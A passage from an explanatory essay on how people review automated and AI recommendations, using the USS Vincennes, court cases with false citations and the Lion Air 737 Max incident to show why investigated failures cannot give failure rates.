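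The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. Under this stress the crew disregarded correct information, which is underreliance. Replacing Patriot's doctrine with one that favours human judgement could therefore prevent one kind of fatal mistake but cause another.

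The comparison has some weaknesses. One of the documents used to show the Navy's caution is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show how that crew had trained. The manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may fail, but it also tells sailors to assume that an aircraft is hostile if it does not respond correctly and time is short. That instruction can push sailors towards firing even when they have been taught to distrust the equipment.

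The disasters also happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting, and there is no count of how often either crew identified targets correctly. The comparison is good evidence that doctrine and training affect how people use automation, but it can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer.

### Why investigated cases cannot give a failure rate

Investigations usually begin after someone has been harmed and can prove it. The errors in the citation cases are public mainly because they were caught after the documents had reached court. If a supervising lawyer at Butler Snow had found the false citations the day before filing, she would have deleted them, and no judge would have written about them.

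The number of scandals is a poor guide to the quality of review because it also depends on how many AI recommendations an agency handles. Suppose a large agency handles 100,000 a year and a small one handles 5,000, and 10 per cent are wrong at both. The large agency's reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors and miss 1,000. The small agency's reviewers catch 10 per cent and miss 450. If each missed error is equally likely to become a scandal, the large agency will have more than twice as many, even though its reviewers catch a much larger share of the errors.

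Whether a failure is investigated also depends on the kind of mistake. A patient who loses coverage may sue, but one who receives unnecessary treatment at the insurer's expense has no reason to complain. Most of these cases therefore involve people who accepted harmful recommendations. Overriding good advice usually attracts attention only when the result is as severe as the Vincennes disaster.

Investigators also know the outcome when they assess a reviewer's decision. An overlooked document seems obviously important once an inquiry has established that it mattered, but the reviewer may have seen it among hundreds of others. To judge whether the reviewer was careless, an investigator would need to know how colleagues handled similar cases that turned out well, and few inquiries collect that evidence.

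The cases can establish how a review failed. For example, time records can show that nobody read the files, and a manual can show that officials did not know why the system had flagged a family.

### A crew that caught the error

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max aircraft to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS did not use AI. It could push the aircraft's nose down in response to data from a faulty sensor, and Kahn and colleagues note that Boeing had not explained the change well to pilots.

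On 28 October 2018, the instruments on the captain's side of a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta gave wrong readings. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain handed the controls to his first officer and found the error by comparing the instruments. After the nose had moved down several times, he switched off the motor that was moving it. The crew then adjusted the aircraft by hand and landed safely.

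The captain could catch the error because he had a second set of instruments that did not depend on the faulty sensor. Handing over the controls also gave him time to think, and an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit to help. The switch worked at once and required no one's permission. A loan officer who has the original documents, enough time and the authority to override is in a similar position.

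But the captain's written report left out important details, including his use of the switch. Engineers did not find the real fault, and the next crew did not know how he had regained control. The same aircraft crashed the following morning, killing all 189 people on board. If the second flight had landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard of the earlier one.
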